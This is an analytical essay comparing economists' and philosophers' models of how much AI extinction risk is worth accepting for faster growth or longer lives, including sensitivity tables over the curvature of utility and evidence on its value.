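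An economy that doubles every seven years forever is worth about as much as a 9 percent cut in the death rate. Infinite consumption is worth a cut to 0.862 percent, or 16 extra years of life expectancy. Jones reports neither equivalence; both come from setting the two versions of his formula equal. No rate of growth can match halving the death rate, because even infinite consumption raises welfare only to 350, while halving the death rate raises it to 438.

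This exchange rate is a good test of whether someone accepts the model with γ = 2. Many people would find it hard to believe that unlimited wealth for all future generations is worth no more than 16 years of life expectancy, but they may be thinking of the medicine that wealth could buy, which the comparison excludes by holding the death rate fixed. The comparison also concerns people who already live like average Americans.

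If nearly all of the acceptable risk comes from medicine, it matters whether society could get the medicine another way. Jones's August 2025 slides list a focus on narrow AI, "e.g. medical research", among possible strategies for reducing the danger, and his formula strongly supports the idea. Suppose a narrow medical AI with no extinction risk had already halved the death rate. Welfare would be 438.1, and a more general AI that raised growth to 10 percent would increase it to 458.0. The planner should then accept an extinction risk of only 4.3 percent for the general AI, compared with the 29.0 percent that Jones calculates when the same AI provides both benefits.

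Medicine may also improve without advanced AI. Jones includes ordinary economic growth in the world without AI but keeps the death rate there at 1 percent forever. If other research would have halved the death rate in 50 years anyway, the cutoff for an AI that halves the death rate now and also raises growth to 10 percent falls from 29.0 to 19.8 percent. If that research would have taken only 25 years, the cutoff falls to 13.9 percent.

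A delay in AI's medical benefits also lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk. In the model, the death rate halves on the day of adoption. If growth started at once but the medical benefits took 20 years to arrive, the cutoff would be 22.6 percent. These variations use Jones's parameters and change only the timing. Each leaves the cutoff well above the growth-only figure of 4.9 percent, but some bring it close enough to the higher estimates of the danger from AI that the decision could go either way.

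### Abolishing ordinary death

Longer life has a ceiling of its own in this model. The most that medicine could do is to eliminate ordinary death completely, so that m_AI is zero. The limiting formula then becomes

cutoff = m₀ / (ρ − b + m₀)

which is 1/2, or 50 percent, with Jones's numbers. The table shows how the cutoff approaches this value as the death rate falls. Apart from the 4.9 and 29.0 percent, Jones reports none of these figures, but they all follow from his formula.

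| Death rate with AI | Life expectancy | Cutoff if consumption gains count for nothing | Cutoff at γ = 2, growth stays at 2% | Cutoff at γ = 2, growth rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0% | 0% | 4.9% |
| 0.9% | 111 years | 5% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| 0.75% | 133 years | 12.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 25% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 0.25% | 400 years | 37.5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 45% | 46.2% | 48.2% |
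| 0% | no limit | 50% | 51.3% | 53.0% |

In the limiting case, every tenth of a percentage point off the death rate adds 5 percentage points to the acceptable risk. But the gain per added year of life expectancy falls quickly. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years adds 25 points, the next doubling adds 12.5, and going from 1,000 years to immortality adds 5. Most of the extra years come so far in the future that discounting leaves little of their value.

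Discounting also limits the extinction risk the planner would accept for immortality. Immortal people who discount the future by 1 percent a year value an endless life as much as 100 undiscounted years. Mortal people with a 1 percent death rate value their remaining life at 50, so abolishing death only doubles welfare. Even an AI that delivered both immortality and infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 53.6 percent at γ = 2. If ρ − b were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the limiting formula would give a maximum acceptable risk of 91 percent.

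## Comparison with other models: mortality left out, or counted alone

Other models include only one of the two gains. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner assume that AI brings enormous growth but does not lengthen lives, and conclude that society should accept almost no extinction risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts by considering only survival. In his simplest model, AI raises life expectancy even with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone.

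This looks like overwhelming support for Jones's result, but other assumptions in the two models explain a good part of the contrast.

### Growth without longer lives

Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over the economy. If its goals match human interests, consumption grows 5 to 40 percent a year, and if they don't, everyone dies at once. The high growth rates come from the assumption that a fully automated economy can expand about as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year.

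They calculate the extinction-risk cutoff for four values of γ (which they write as θ), from 0.7 to 2, and for discount rates from 0.2 to 5 percent. The table gives their results at a 3 percent discount rate.

| Growth with AI | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | any risk below 100% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 20% | any risk below 100% | 34.9% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
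| 30% | any risk below 100% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | any risk below 100% | 52.9% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5 and treat 30 percent growth as the optimists' forecast, which gives a cutoff of 0.28 percent. They conclude that a planner with γ above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Under log utility, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount rises steeply with growth.

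They reach the same conclusion for dangers that arrive later. A planner with γ = 1.5 would still adopt an AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided the end came at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. If the yearly danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ = 1.5 would never adopt the AI.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction, but in their results this holds consistently only when γ is 1 or below. With log utility, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the cutoff from 34 to 88 percent at 30 percent growth. With γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the cutoff from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, because a patient planner gives more weight to the distant years in which ordinary growth has nearly caught up. The gain from lower mortality, by contrast,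 always increases with patience.

### How much of the caution comes from the value of life

A cutoff of 0.0012 percent is far below any cutoff in Jones's model, even though his growth-only calculation also leaves mortality unchanged. At γ = 2, he gets 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, while Growiec and Prettner get 0.0009 percent. The difference in discount rates is much too small to explain the gap between these results.

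This is because the two models value a year of life differently. Jones chooses his constant, ū, so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with the prices governments put on safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which is roughly what one gets by setting the minimum at one dollar a year.

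If life is already worth living on a dollar a year, people on $47,000 are extremely close to the ceiling on utility. With γ = 1.5, a year of their lives is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million. With γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or over $2 billion. By comparison, American agencies value a person's whole remaining life at around $10 million. With log utility, a year is worth only 11 years of consumption, so those results are much closer to Jones's.

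The next table varies this scale and whether medicine is included, one at a time, to separate their effects. It keeps the 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, and assumes that one percentage point of the discount rate reflects ordinary death, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 2.5 percent. Only the 0.28 and 0.0012 percent figures are Growiec and Prettner's; the rest are calculated from their welfare formula.

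| What AI brings | Their scale, γ = 1.5 | Their scale, γ = 2 | Year of life reset to 6, γ = 1.5 | Year of life reset to 6, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% growth | 0.28% | 0.0012% | 15.8% | 7.8% |
| Halved death rate | 16.7% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 17.2% |
| Both | 16.9% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% |

The mortality gain is worth about 17 percent in every column. The growth gain ranges from almost nothing to 15.8 percent, depending on γ and the value of a year of life. So the model supports Jones's claim that lower mortality can justify risks that growth cannot, but most of the extreme caution in its results comes from valuing a year of life at hundreds or thousands of years of consumption.

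The third column gives Jones weaker support. With γ = 1.5, a value of life in line with government practice and permanent growth of 30 percent, the mortality and consumption gains are almost equal. Growth also matters a good deal here, since the cutoff rises from 6.6 percent at 5 percent growth to 16.6 percent at 40 percent growth. Under the optimists' growth forecast and a 3 percent discount rate, the mortality gain is clearly larger at γ = 2 but only barely larger at γ = 1.5.

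Growiec and Prettner note that AI would be more attractive if it lowered the risk of extinction from other causes. They call this equivalent to Jones's exercise with lower mortality, but set it aside because that risk is so small. Without AI, humanity's expected lifespan would be at least a few hundred thousand years if natural hazards were the only threat, though nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred.

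Reducing extinction risk and reducing individual mortality are equivalent in the algebra, but the reductions differ greatly in size. If humanity's expected lifespan without AI is 3,000 years, the yearly extinction risk is about 0.03 percent, and eliminating it would justify an AI risk of only about 1 percent at their discount rate. Jones assumes that AI lowers the yearly chance of dying from any cause, such as cancer or heart disease, which is 1 percent in his model. The small background risk of extinction is therefore no reason to leave medical gains out of the model.

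### Survival counted alone

Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares creating superintelligent AI to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept a substantial chance of dying in surgery, because without it they would die only a little later.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without AI and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. With a constant chance of dying, remaining life expectancy is 1/m₀ years in the first case and 1/m₁ in the second. Bostrom also gives each year a quality weight, q₀ without AI and q₁ with it. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching is better when

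(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

Solving for x gives the rule

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without AI at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He assumes that with AI, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, launching AI raises life expectancy as long as the extinction risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. If AI adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent.

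With equal quality weights, this is the formula for Jones's mortality-only case without discounting. The numbers are larger because Bostrom assumes a much bigger medical advance and gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. A discount rate of 1 percent in his go/no-go rule reduces the 97 percent limit to 69 percent, and a rate of 3 percent reduces it to 44 percent. For the smaller advance, from 40 years to 60, the limit at a 3 percent discount rate is 15 percent. These discounted limits are calculated from his death rates and agree with his own tables on when to launch. He also considers a case where each extra year is worth less than the one before, which makes the planner somewhat more cautious.

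Consumption could enter Bostrom's model through the quality weights, but his assumptions about quality differ sharply from Jones's. Bostrom tries values of q₁ that are two and ten times q₀. If AI made life ten times better without making it any longer, his rule would allow an extinction risk of 90 percent, compared with 33 percent for 20 extra years alone. Under Jones's utility function with γ = 2, even infinite consumption would make an average American's year only a sixth better. That gain would justify a risk of 14 percent by itself, and would raise the limit for 20 extra years from 33 to 43 percent.

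So counting life-years does not automatically make longevity the larger gain. Longevity is the larger gain in Jones's model because higher consumption can make a year of life only slightly better than it is today. Someone who expects AI to make life many times better, through better mental health or experiences that nobody can yet imagine, has a reason to accept large risks even if AI does not lengthen lives. The disagreement over γ and the ceiling on utility is about whether higher consumption could produce such an improvement.

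### The dispute over the 97 percent

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the paper for counting only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make the case for caring about the far future. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and many living people care about that. Häggström thinks most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000.

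His other main complaint is about consent. He wants at least "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone takes such a gamble on behalf of humanity, and he finds no discussion of this in Bostrom's paper. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, where someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can argue for a fast launch, then say he was only working out what follows from one moral perspective.

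A reader who replied to the paper online made the objection more concrete. Because Bostrom's rule depends only on the expected share of people who die, it treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild.

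Bostrom answered that the 97 percent comes from his simplest model and is the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not a standard for acceptable risk. That model ignores how the benefits are distributed and whether extra years lose value, and he introduced the later models to address some of these omissions. He added that deliberately killing part of the population could be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers and warning that the best timeline also depends on factors the paper leaves out.

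This answer deals with the 97 percent, but it doesn't fully answer Häggström. The paper's abstract says that even high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting", which sounds like more than a calculation of life expectancy. Bostrom's position is easier to defend when he says that the interests of living people are one part of a reasonable moral view, and that it is useful to know what they imply. Like Jones, he treats the death of everyone as the sum of individual deaths, which is why a medical gain can offset so much extinction risk in both models. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may reasonably be more averse to extinction than to the same risk of their own death.

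### Waiting for a safer AI

All the cutoffs so far apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research is making progress, a planner can also launch later at a lower risk, and this option changes the numbers more than anything else in these models.

Bostrom's own assumptions show how much. Suppose the extinction risk shrinks continuously at a rate k. (A fall of 10 percent over a year corresponds to k = 0.105, and a fall of 50 percent to k = 0.693.) Waiting another year reduces the risk, but some people die of ordinary causes before the launch. Without discounting or any change in the quality of life, the two effects balance when the extinction risk has fallen to

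(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Without safety progress, k is zero and the formula gives the familiar 97 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner should wait to launch until it reaches 18.6 percent; if it falls by 50 percent a year, until it reaches 3.4 percent. Bostrom does not write out this formula, but it reproduces his waiting times. For example, he finds that the best delay is 9.4 years when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, which is how long that risk takes to reach 18.6 percent.

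In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers can work on the finished system, so he often recommends moving quickly until the AI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. He also notes that a medical breakthrough from another source could justify a much longer wait. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, postponing the launch for 50 years might make sense, because most people alive today could still expect to benefit.

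Houlden added the option of waiting to Jones's first model, where AI raises growth but not life expectancy, so a delay reduces only consumption. He considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the planner was very patient or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. In the best case it raised welfare by 3.27 percent, and in others it lowered welfare slightly. Houlden also solved for the best length of pause when the yearly risk falls by 10 percent for each year of waiting. He has since reported an error in the code for that part, and says he finds worthwhile pauses with new code.

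Houlden did not combine waiting with a mortality gain, so his extension doesn't test which gain matters more, but Jones's second model can. The next table assumes γ = 2 and a one-time extinction risk that falls by 10 percent for every year of delay, while consumption keeps growing at 2 percent a year and people keep dying at 1 percent a year. The last column gives the largest risk at which the planner would launch today instead of waiting. These thresholds follow from Jones's welfare formula, but neither Jones nor Houlden reports them.

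| What AI brings | Cutoff if the choice is now or never | Largest risk for launching today, if waiting makes AI safer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Halved death rate | 25.8% | 4.0% |
| Both | 29.0% | 5.2% |

Lower mortality still justifies about two and a half times as much risk as growth does, down from five times. A planner who refuses the AI today loses its benefits for a few years rather than forever, and going a few years without better medicine is much less harmful than never having it. Someone who puts the risk at 7 percent would now wait about three years even for an AI that both raises growth and lowers mortality, whereas in the now-or-never model they would launch it immediately.

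Houlden also adds ordinary growth, which strengthens the ranking because it makes extra growth from AI less valuable and barely changes the value of surviving.

### When extra people count for less

The post by harsimony changes a different part of Jones's model, the fixed birth rate, because harsimony doubts that such a powerful technology would leave it unchanged. The modified model uses the overall population growth rate and assumes AI raises it from 1 to 2 percent a year. If consumption growth is also infinite, the acceptable extinction risk is 52 percent. Jones's formula depends only on births minus deaths, so an extra percentage point of population growth is worth exactly as much as eliminating a death rate of 1 percent.

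This version has the absurd implication that, with fast enough population growth, the planner would accept near-certain extinction. To prevent this, harsimony assumes that each additional person counts for less as the population grows. If the value of population rises with its logarithm, the acceptable risk falls to 36 percent. If the value flattens out faster, as utility from consumption does when γ is above 1, the acceptable risk is 8 percent.

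The last case reverses Jones's ranking. When harsimony starts the model from today's population, the acceptable risk stays at 8 percent no matter how fast AI makes the population grow. The total is already near its ceiling, so extra people add almost nothing to it, and nearly all of the 8 percent comes from infinite consumption.

Jones's mortality result therefore holds only if additional life does not quickly lose value to the planner. But harsimony's planner treats a new person the same as an extra century for someone already alive, and many people would want to distinguish the two. Bostrom's model includes no new people, and its mortality gain is larger than in any version of Jones's model.

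### Paying to reduce a risk worth taking

In his paper on safety spending, Jones argues that society is probably investing far too little in reducing the danger from AI, although his high cutoffs might suggest that he is relaxed about it. He describes the questions in the two papers as complementary. In the first, he considers whether to adopt a risky AI. In the second, he assumes that someone will develop it and considers how much to spend on making it safer.

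He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the GDP per person of about $85,000.

What society should actually spend also depends on whether the money works. In Jones's model, people pay for safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if they consumed it. This gives

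share of income spent on safety / share consumed = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For a cautious estimate, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01, the risk at 1 percent and the value of an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8 percent, the share of GDP that society should spend each year on reducing the risk.

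Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent over the next decade, money can eliminate at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. Average optimal spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. These results count only people alive today. Giving modest weight to future generations raises the average to 18.4 percent.

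Growiec and Prettner get even larger sums by asking what a planner would pay to remove the danger completely. With log utility, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Jones's percentages are lower partly because his planner faces smaller risks and can buy only a partial reduction. All three economists still conclude that current spending is much too low.

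All of this is consistent with a cutoff of 29 percent. The cutoff is the highest risk at which taking the gamble is better than refusing it, and a patient who agrees to an operation with a 10 percent risk of death would still pay for a better surgeon. In Jones's first paper, with γ = 2, welfare is 325 without AI and 458 with an AI that provides both benefits, if humanity survives. At a 10 percent risk, expected welfare is 412, so the planner takes the gamble. Cutting the risk to 9 percent would add 4.6, which equals 4.6 years of average consumption for every person alive today.

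If the AI raised only growth, the same one-point cut in risk would be worth 3.4 years of consumption. Longer lives would make the gamble more attractive, which raises Jones's cutoff. They would also give people more to lose if it fails, which raises the amount worth spending on safety.

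## Estimates of how fast marginal utility falls

Jones's main results assume that γ is 2 or 3. The next table applies his formula to a wider range of γ, keeping his other baseline values. The figures for faster growth and for both gains together at γ = 2 and γ = 3 are his. The others are calculated from his formula, or from its log version when γ is 1.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% | Death rate halves | Both |
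|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 36% | 28% | 59% |
| 1.1 | 26% | 28% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 27% |

As γ rises from 1 to 3, the growth-only cutoff falls by a factor of 19, while the mortality-only cutoff falls by three percentage points. The two cutoffs are equal when γ is about 1.08. Below that value, faster growth justifies more extinction risk than a halved death rate does, which reverses Jones's ranking.

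When γ is 0.8 or lower, 10 percent growth makes utility rise at least as fast as the model's discount rate. Total welfare is then infinite, so at γ = 0.5, for example, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

The crossover point also depends on the growth forecast. With permanent growth of 5 percent, the upper end of what Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, the crossover is about 0.83, so halving the death rate is the larger gain even under log utility (γ = 1). With 30 percent growth it is about 1.23, and with an immediate singularity about 1.31. So if γ is clearly above 1.3, halving the death rate justifies more risk than any amount of consumption.

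### Evidence from work, saving and happiness

When a worker's hourly wage rises, each hour of work buys more, which is a reason to work more. But the worker is also richer and values extra goods less, which is a reason to work less. If marginal utility fell very fast, the second effect would far outweigh the first, and people would cut their hours sharply as wages rose. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, used this reasoning to estimate γ. In the simplest case, where wages are a person's only income, a 1 percent wage rise changes the value of what an extra hour buys by 1 − γ percent, so people work longer hours if γ is below 1 and shorter hours if it is above 1.

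In practice, people don't cut their hours sharply when wages rise. Chetty took 33 sets of estimates from research on topics including tax changes, lottery winners and married women's work, and found an average γ of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. But people may enjoy consumption more when they work more, which would keep them working even if γ were high. To put an upper limit on this effect, Chetty looked at how much people reduce their spending when they lose a job, become disabled or retire. They reduced it by no more than about 15 percent, and allowing for this raised the average γ to 0.97. For γ to be much above 2, people would have to cut their hours more in response to a wage rise than they did in any of the 33 sets of estimates.

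These numbers may be too low. *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply* (Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues, 2024) found that publication bias, the tendency to publish large and statistically significant results, has exaggerated estimates of how strongly working hours respond to temporary wage changes. Chetty's method uses a related measure, the response to lasting wage changes, and γ is inversely proportional to that response. If estimates of it were twice the true value and everything else were measured correctly, the average γ of 0.71 would become 1.42, above the crossover.

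Evidence from saving points to a higher γ. A rise in interest rates rewards people for spending less now and more later, but people with a high γ dislike uneven consumption and hardly change their plans. In the standard model, a one-point rise in the interest rate raises a person's consumption growth by 1/γ points. The economist Robert Hall concluded in 1988 that American consumption barely responded to interest rates, which implies a γ far above 2. Havranek (2013) collected 2,735 estimates from 169 published studies and found that researchers had reported negative and insignificant results too rarely. After correcting for this, Havranek found an average response of zero in data on whole economies and 0.3 to 0.4 points in data on people who own assets such as shares. The second range implies a γ between 2.5 and 3.3. Havranek concludes that responses above 0.8, which correspond to a γ below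 1.25, are inconsistent with most of the evidence.

A response of zero would mean that γ is infinite, which is hard to believe. More likely, many households can't borrow or don't pay much attention to interest rates. In 2006 Fatih Guvenen argued that national averages also mislead because most households own no shares, while the wealthy minority who do are much more willing to shift spending over time. Havranek, Horvath, Irsova and Rusnak also found stronger responses in rich countries and among rich households. If this difference reflects people's preferences, the rich have a lower γ than the poor.

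Surveys of life satisfaction can be used to estimate γ without inferring it from behaviour. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) used six large surveys from more than 50 countries, in which people rated their happiness or satisfaction with life. They fitted the standard utility function to the answers, controlling for age, education, marriage and employment. Their estimates of γ ranged from 1.19 to 1.34 across the surveys, with a combined estimate of 1.26. They also tested whether people compress the top of the scale, so that going from 8 to 9 requires a larger real improvement than going from 5 to 6. They found some evidence of this, but correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

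The surveys agree closely, but they compare richer and poorer people within the same country and year. As Layard and colleagues acknowledge, their results cannot explain why average happiness has changed so little as countries have become richer. AI-driven growth would raise almost everyone's income together. If people's satisfaction depends partly on having more than their neighbours, that growth would raise their satisfaction less than the surveys suggest.

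In Jones's utility function, the same γ describes how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that measure the two separately. Publication bias had inflated the average about sevenfold. After correction, the average γ for risk was 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance research, which concentrates on asset prices. Elminejad and colleagues warn that the value of 1 doesn't justify log utility, because the evidence on saving implies a γ of about 3 for consumption over time. It isn't obvious which γ belongs in a model of AI, because the decision is a gamble but the reward is higher consumption over many decades.

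The next table puts the estimates into Jones's formula. None of these researchers calculated extinction-risk cutoffs.

| Evidence | Source | γ | Growth rises to 10% | Death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, before adjustment | Chetty | 0.71 | any risk below 100% | 32% |
| Hours of work, after adjustment | Chetty | 0.97 | 41% | 29% |
| Attitudes to risk, economics | Elminejad and colleagues | 1 | 36% | 28% |
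| Life satisfaction | Layard and colleagues | 1.26 | 17% | 27% |
| Saving by owners of assets | Havranek | 2.5–3.3 | 1.5–2.9% | 25–26% |
| Attitudes to risk, finance | Elminejad and colleagues | 2–7 | 0.3–4.9% | 25–26% |

Four of these six estimates are below 1.3, where the ranking can depend on how fast AI makes the economy grow. Jones's γ of 2 is defensible, but the evidence doesn't rule out values near 1. Growiec and Prettner are too confident when they call a γ of 1.5 empirically reasonable in *The Economics of p(doom)*, citing Chetty and Guvenen. Before the adjustment for spending, only three of Chetty's 33 sets of estimates gave a γ above 1.25. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a large risk is worth accepting at γ = 1, but almost none is at 1.5.

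Uncertainty about γ strengthens the case for growth. Suppose a planner assigns equal probability to γ = 1 and γ = 2 and averages the welfare totals from the two versions of Jones's formula. The growth-only cutoff is 24 percent, well above the midpoint of 36 and 4.9 percent, because the gain from growth is so much larger under log utility (γ = 1). The mortality-only cutoff is 27 percent. If the planner also allowed even a tiny chance that γ is 0.71, expected welfare with 10 percent growth would be infinite, which is a good reason to distrust the assumption that such growth could last forever.

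Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, doubts that any of these methods can measure marginal utility without strong assumptions. He calls the inference from risky choices "logically flawed". Choices between gambles show which gamble someone prefers, but many scales of wellbeing would lead to the same choices, and marginal utility falls at a different rate on each. He finds a similar error in the inference from saving. Surveys avoid that problem only by assuming that every step on the happiness scale represents the same change in wellbeing for every person.

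His objection is weaker when a person is deciding whether to accept the AI gamble for themselves, because that choice depends on their preferences between gambles. Jones's planner adds up the wellbeing of different people, which makes the objection stronger.

### Evidence from health

Health spending, unlike work and saving, involves a choice between consumption and survival, which is the trade-off at the centre of Jones's model. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) argued that Americans spend a growing share of their income on health because the marginal utility of consumption falls quickly as people get richer, while an extra year of life stays as valuable as ever. They projected that the best share of income to spend on health would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

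Their explanation works much better when γ is above 1. It follows the same logic as Jones's later formula for AI safety spending, in which the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is proportional to the value of life. Doubling consumption raises the best ratio of health spending to other spending by only 12 percent under log utility, but more than doubles it when γ = 2, as long as extra health spending remains equally effective.

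Health's share of spending has also risen in other rich countries, so the peculiarities of American insurance can't fully explain the rise. But new treatments would increase health spending even if γ were 1, because they give people more to buy. The trend therefore supports a γ above 1 but doesn't show how far above.

The value of a statistical life provides a more direct test. Jones's definition of v implies that when a person's consumption rises by 1 percent, the amount they would pay for an extra year of life rises by γ + 1/v percent. For an average American, that is about 1.2 percent under log utility and 2.2 percent with γ = 2. Chetty mentions an argument by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow that this relationship limits how large γ can be, because if marginal utility fell quickly, rich people would pay vastly more than others to protect their lives.

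On average, studies estimate that the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death rises by only about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. Taken literally, that implies a γ (the percentage fall in marginal utility for each 1 percent rise in consumption) of about 0.4. With that value, the model's planner would accept almost any extinction risk in exchange for 10 percent growth.

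Relying on a γ of 0.4 would be a mistake, because it is lower than nearly all the other evidence allows and would leave the rise in health spending unexplained. People also react to the prospect of death with fear and other strong emotions that a simple utility function leaves out, so what they pay to avoid a tiny risk may be a poor guide to how they value a whole year of life. Still, the low estimates are a serious problem for Jones, because he uses the value of a statistical life to set v at 6, and the same kind of evidence contradicts how v rises with income in his model.

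### Beyond the range of the data

Most of the evidence on γ comes from people whose incomes differ at most a few-fold. Layard and colleagues left out people whose incomes were furthest from what their age, education and other characteristics predicted. In surveys that recorded only income bands, they assumed everyone in the top band earned 1.5 times the band's lower limit. Jones's model applies the same utility function to a 55-fold rise in consumption, or an infinite one. He told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10 percent a year would make everyone "as rich as Bill Gates", but none of these studies can show how much better an ordinary person's life would then be.

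Gaps of this size exist between countries, so a utility function that is accurate for a 55-fold gain should also give sensible results for a 50-fold loss. With γ = 2, however, the function implies that life after such a loss is far worse than death. Under log utility, a person with a fiftieth of average American consumption has a utility of 2.1, about a third of the average American's 6. If γ is the same at every level of consumption and Americans value a year of life at 6, a γ above about 1.2 implies that people in the poorest countries would be better off dead. At γ = 1.2, 10 percent growth justifies an extinction risk of 20 percent, and a halved death rate justifies 27 percent.

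This is a strong argument against a γ of 2 across the whole range of human incomes. It doesn't exclude a γ of 2 for rich people, because γ may rise as people run out of things they want. But γ may also be lower for very large gains than for moderate ones. In *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* (2004), Chetty studied people with some spending that is hard to change, such as the cost of a home that is expensive to sell. A moderate loss of income forces them to cut everything else, so they are very averse to it. After a large change they would move house and adjust all their spending, so utility is less curved over large changes than over moderate ones. Estimates of γ from moderate changes in income could therefore understate the value of enormous wealth.

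The next table shows how much this could matter, assuming γ is 2 until consumption reaches some multiple of today's American average and 1 after that. Jones's other values are unchanged.

| Consumption at which γ falls from 2 to 1 | Growth rises to 10% | Death rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's average | 23% | 27% |
| 5 times | 12% | 26% |
| 10 times | 8.3% | 26% |
| γ stays at 2 | 4.9% | 26% |

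Growth becomes far more valuable, but halving the death rate still justifies more risk than growth does in every row. In the first three rows, however, utility no longer has a ceiling, so an immediate singularity that made consumption infinite would again justify any risk short of certain extinction.

New kinds of goods are one reason marginal utility might not fall much, since without them people might lose interest in earning more. Chetty's evidence includes the decline in working hours over the past century, when wages rose greatly and many new goods appeared. That decline implies a γ slightly higher than his other evidence does, but still no more than about 2. So marginal utility fell despite the new goods, but people remained willing to work for them.

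New goods could also raise the ceiling on utility, as Trammell suggested. In Jones's formula, a ceiling that rises by 0.5 percent a year is worth the same as a death rate that is 0.5 percentage points lower. Either change cuts the rate at which the model discounts life at the ceiling from 2 percent a year to 1.5 percent. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling this fast forever, and it stayed fixed without AI, 10 percent growth would justify an extinction risk of 29 percent without any medical progress.

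If the best possible year of life improved by half a percent a year, after 200 years it would be 2.7 times as good as it is now. Nobody knows whether inventions could improve life that much. Estimates of γ can't settle the question, because they describe how people value the goods that exist when researchers collect the data.

### Rich and poor people

The growth-only cutoff differs between people even if they all have the same γ, because v rises with consumption. The next table uses γ = 2 and assumes everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

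| Consumption (American average = 100%) | Value of a year of life (v) | Growth rises to 10% | Death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1 | 18% | 28% |
| 57% | 3 | 8.7% | 26% |
| 100% | 6 | 4.9% | 26% |
| 186% | 12 | 2.6% | 25% |

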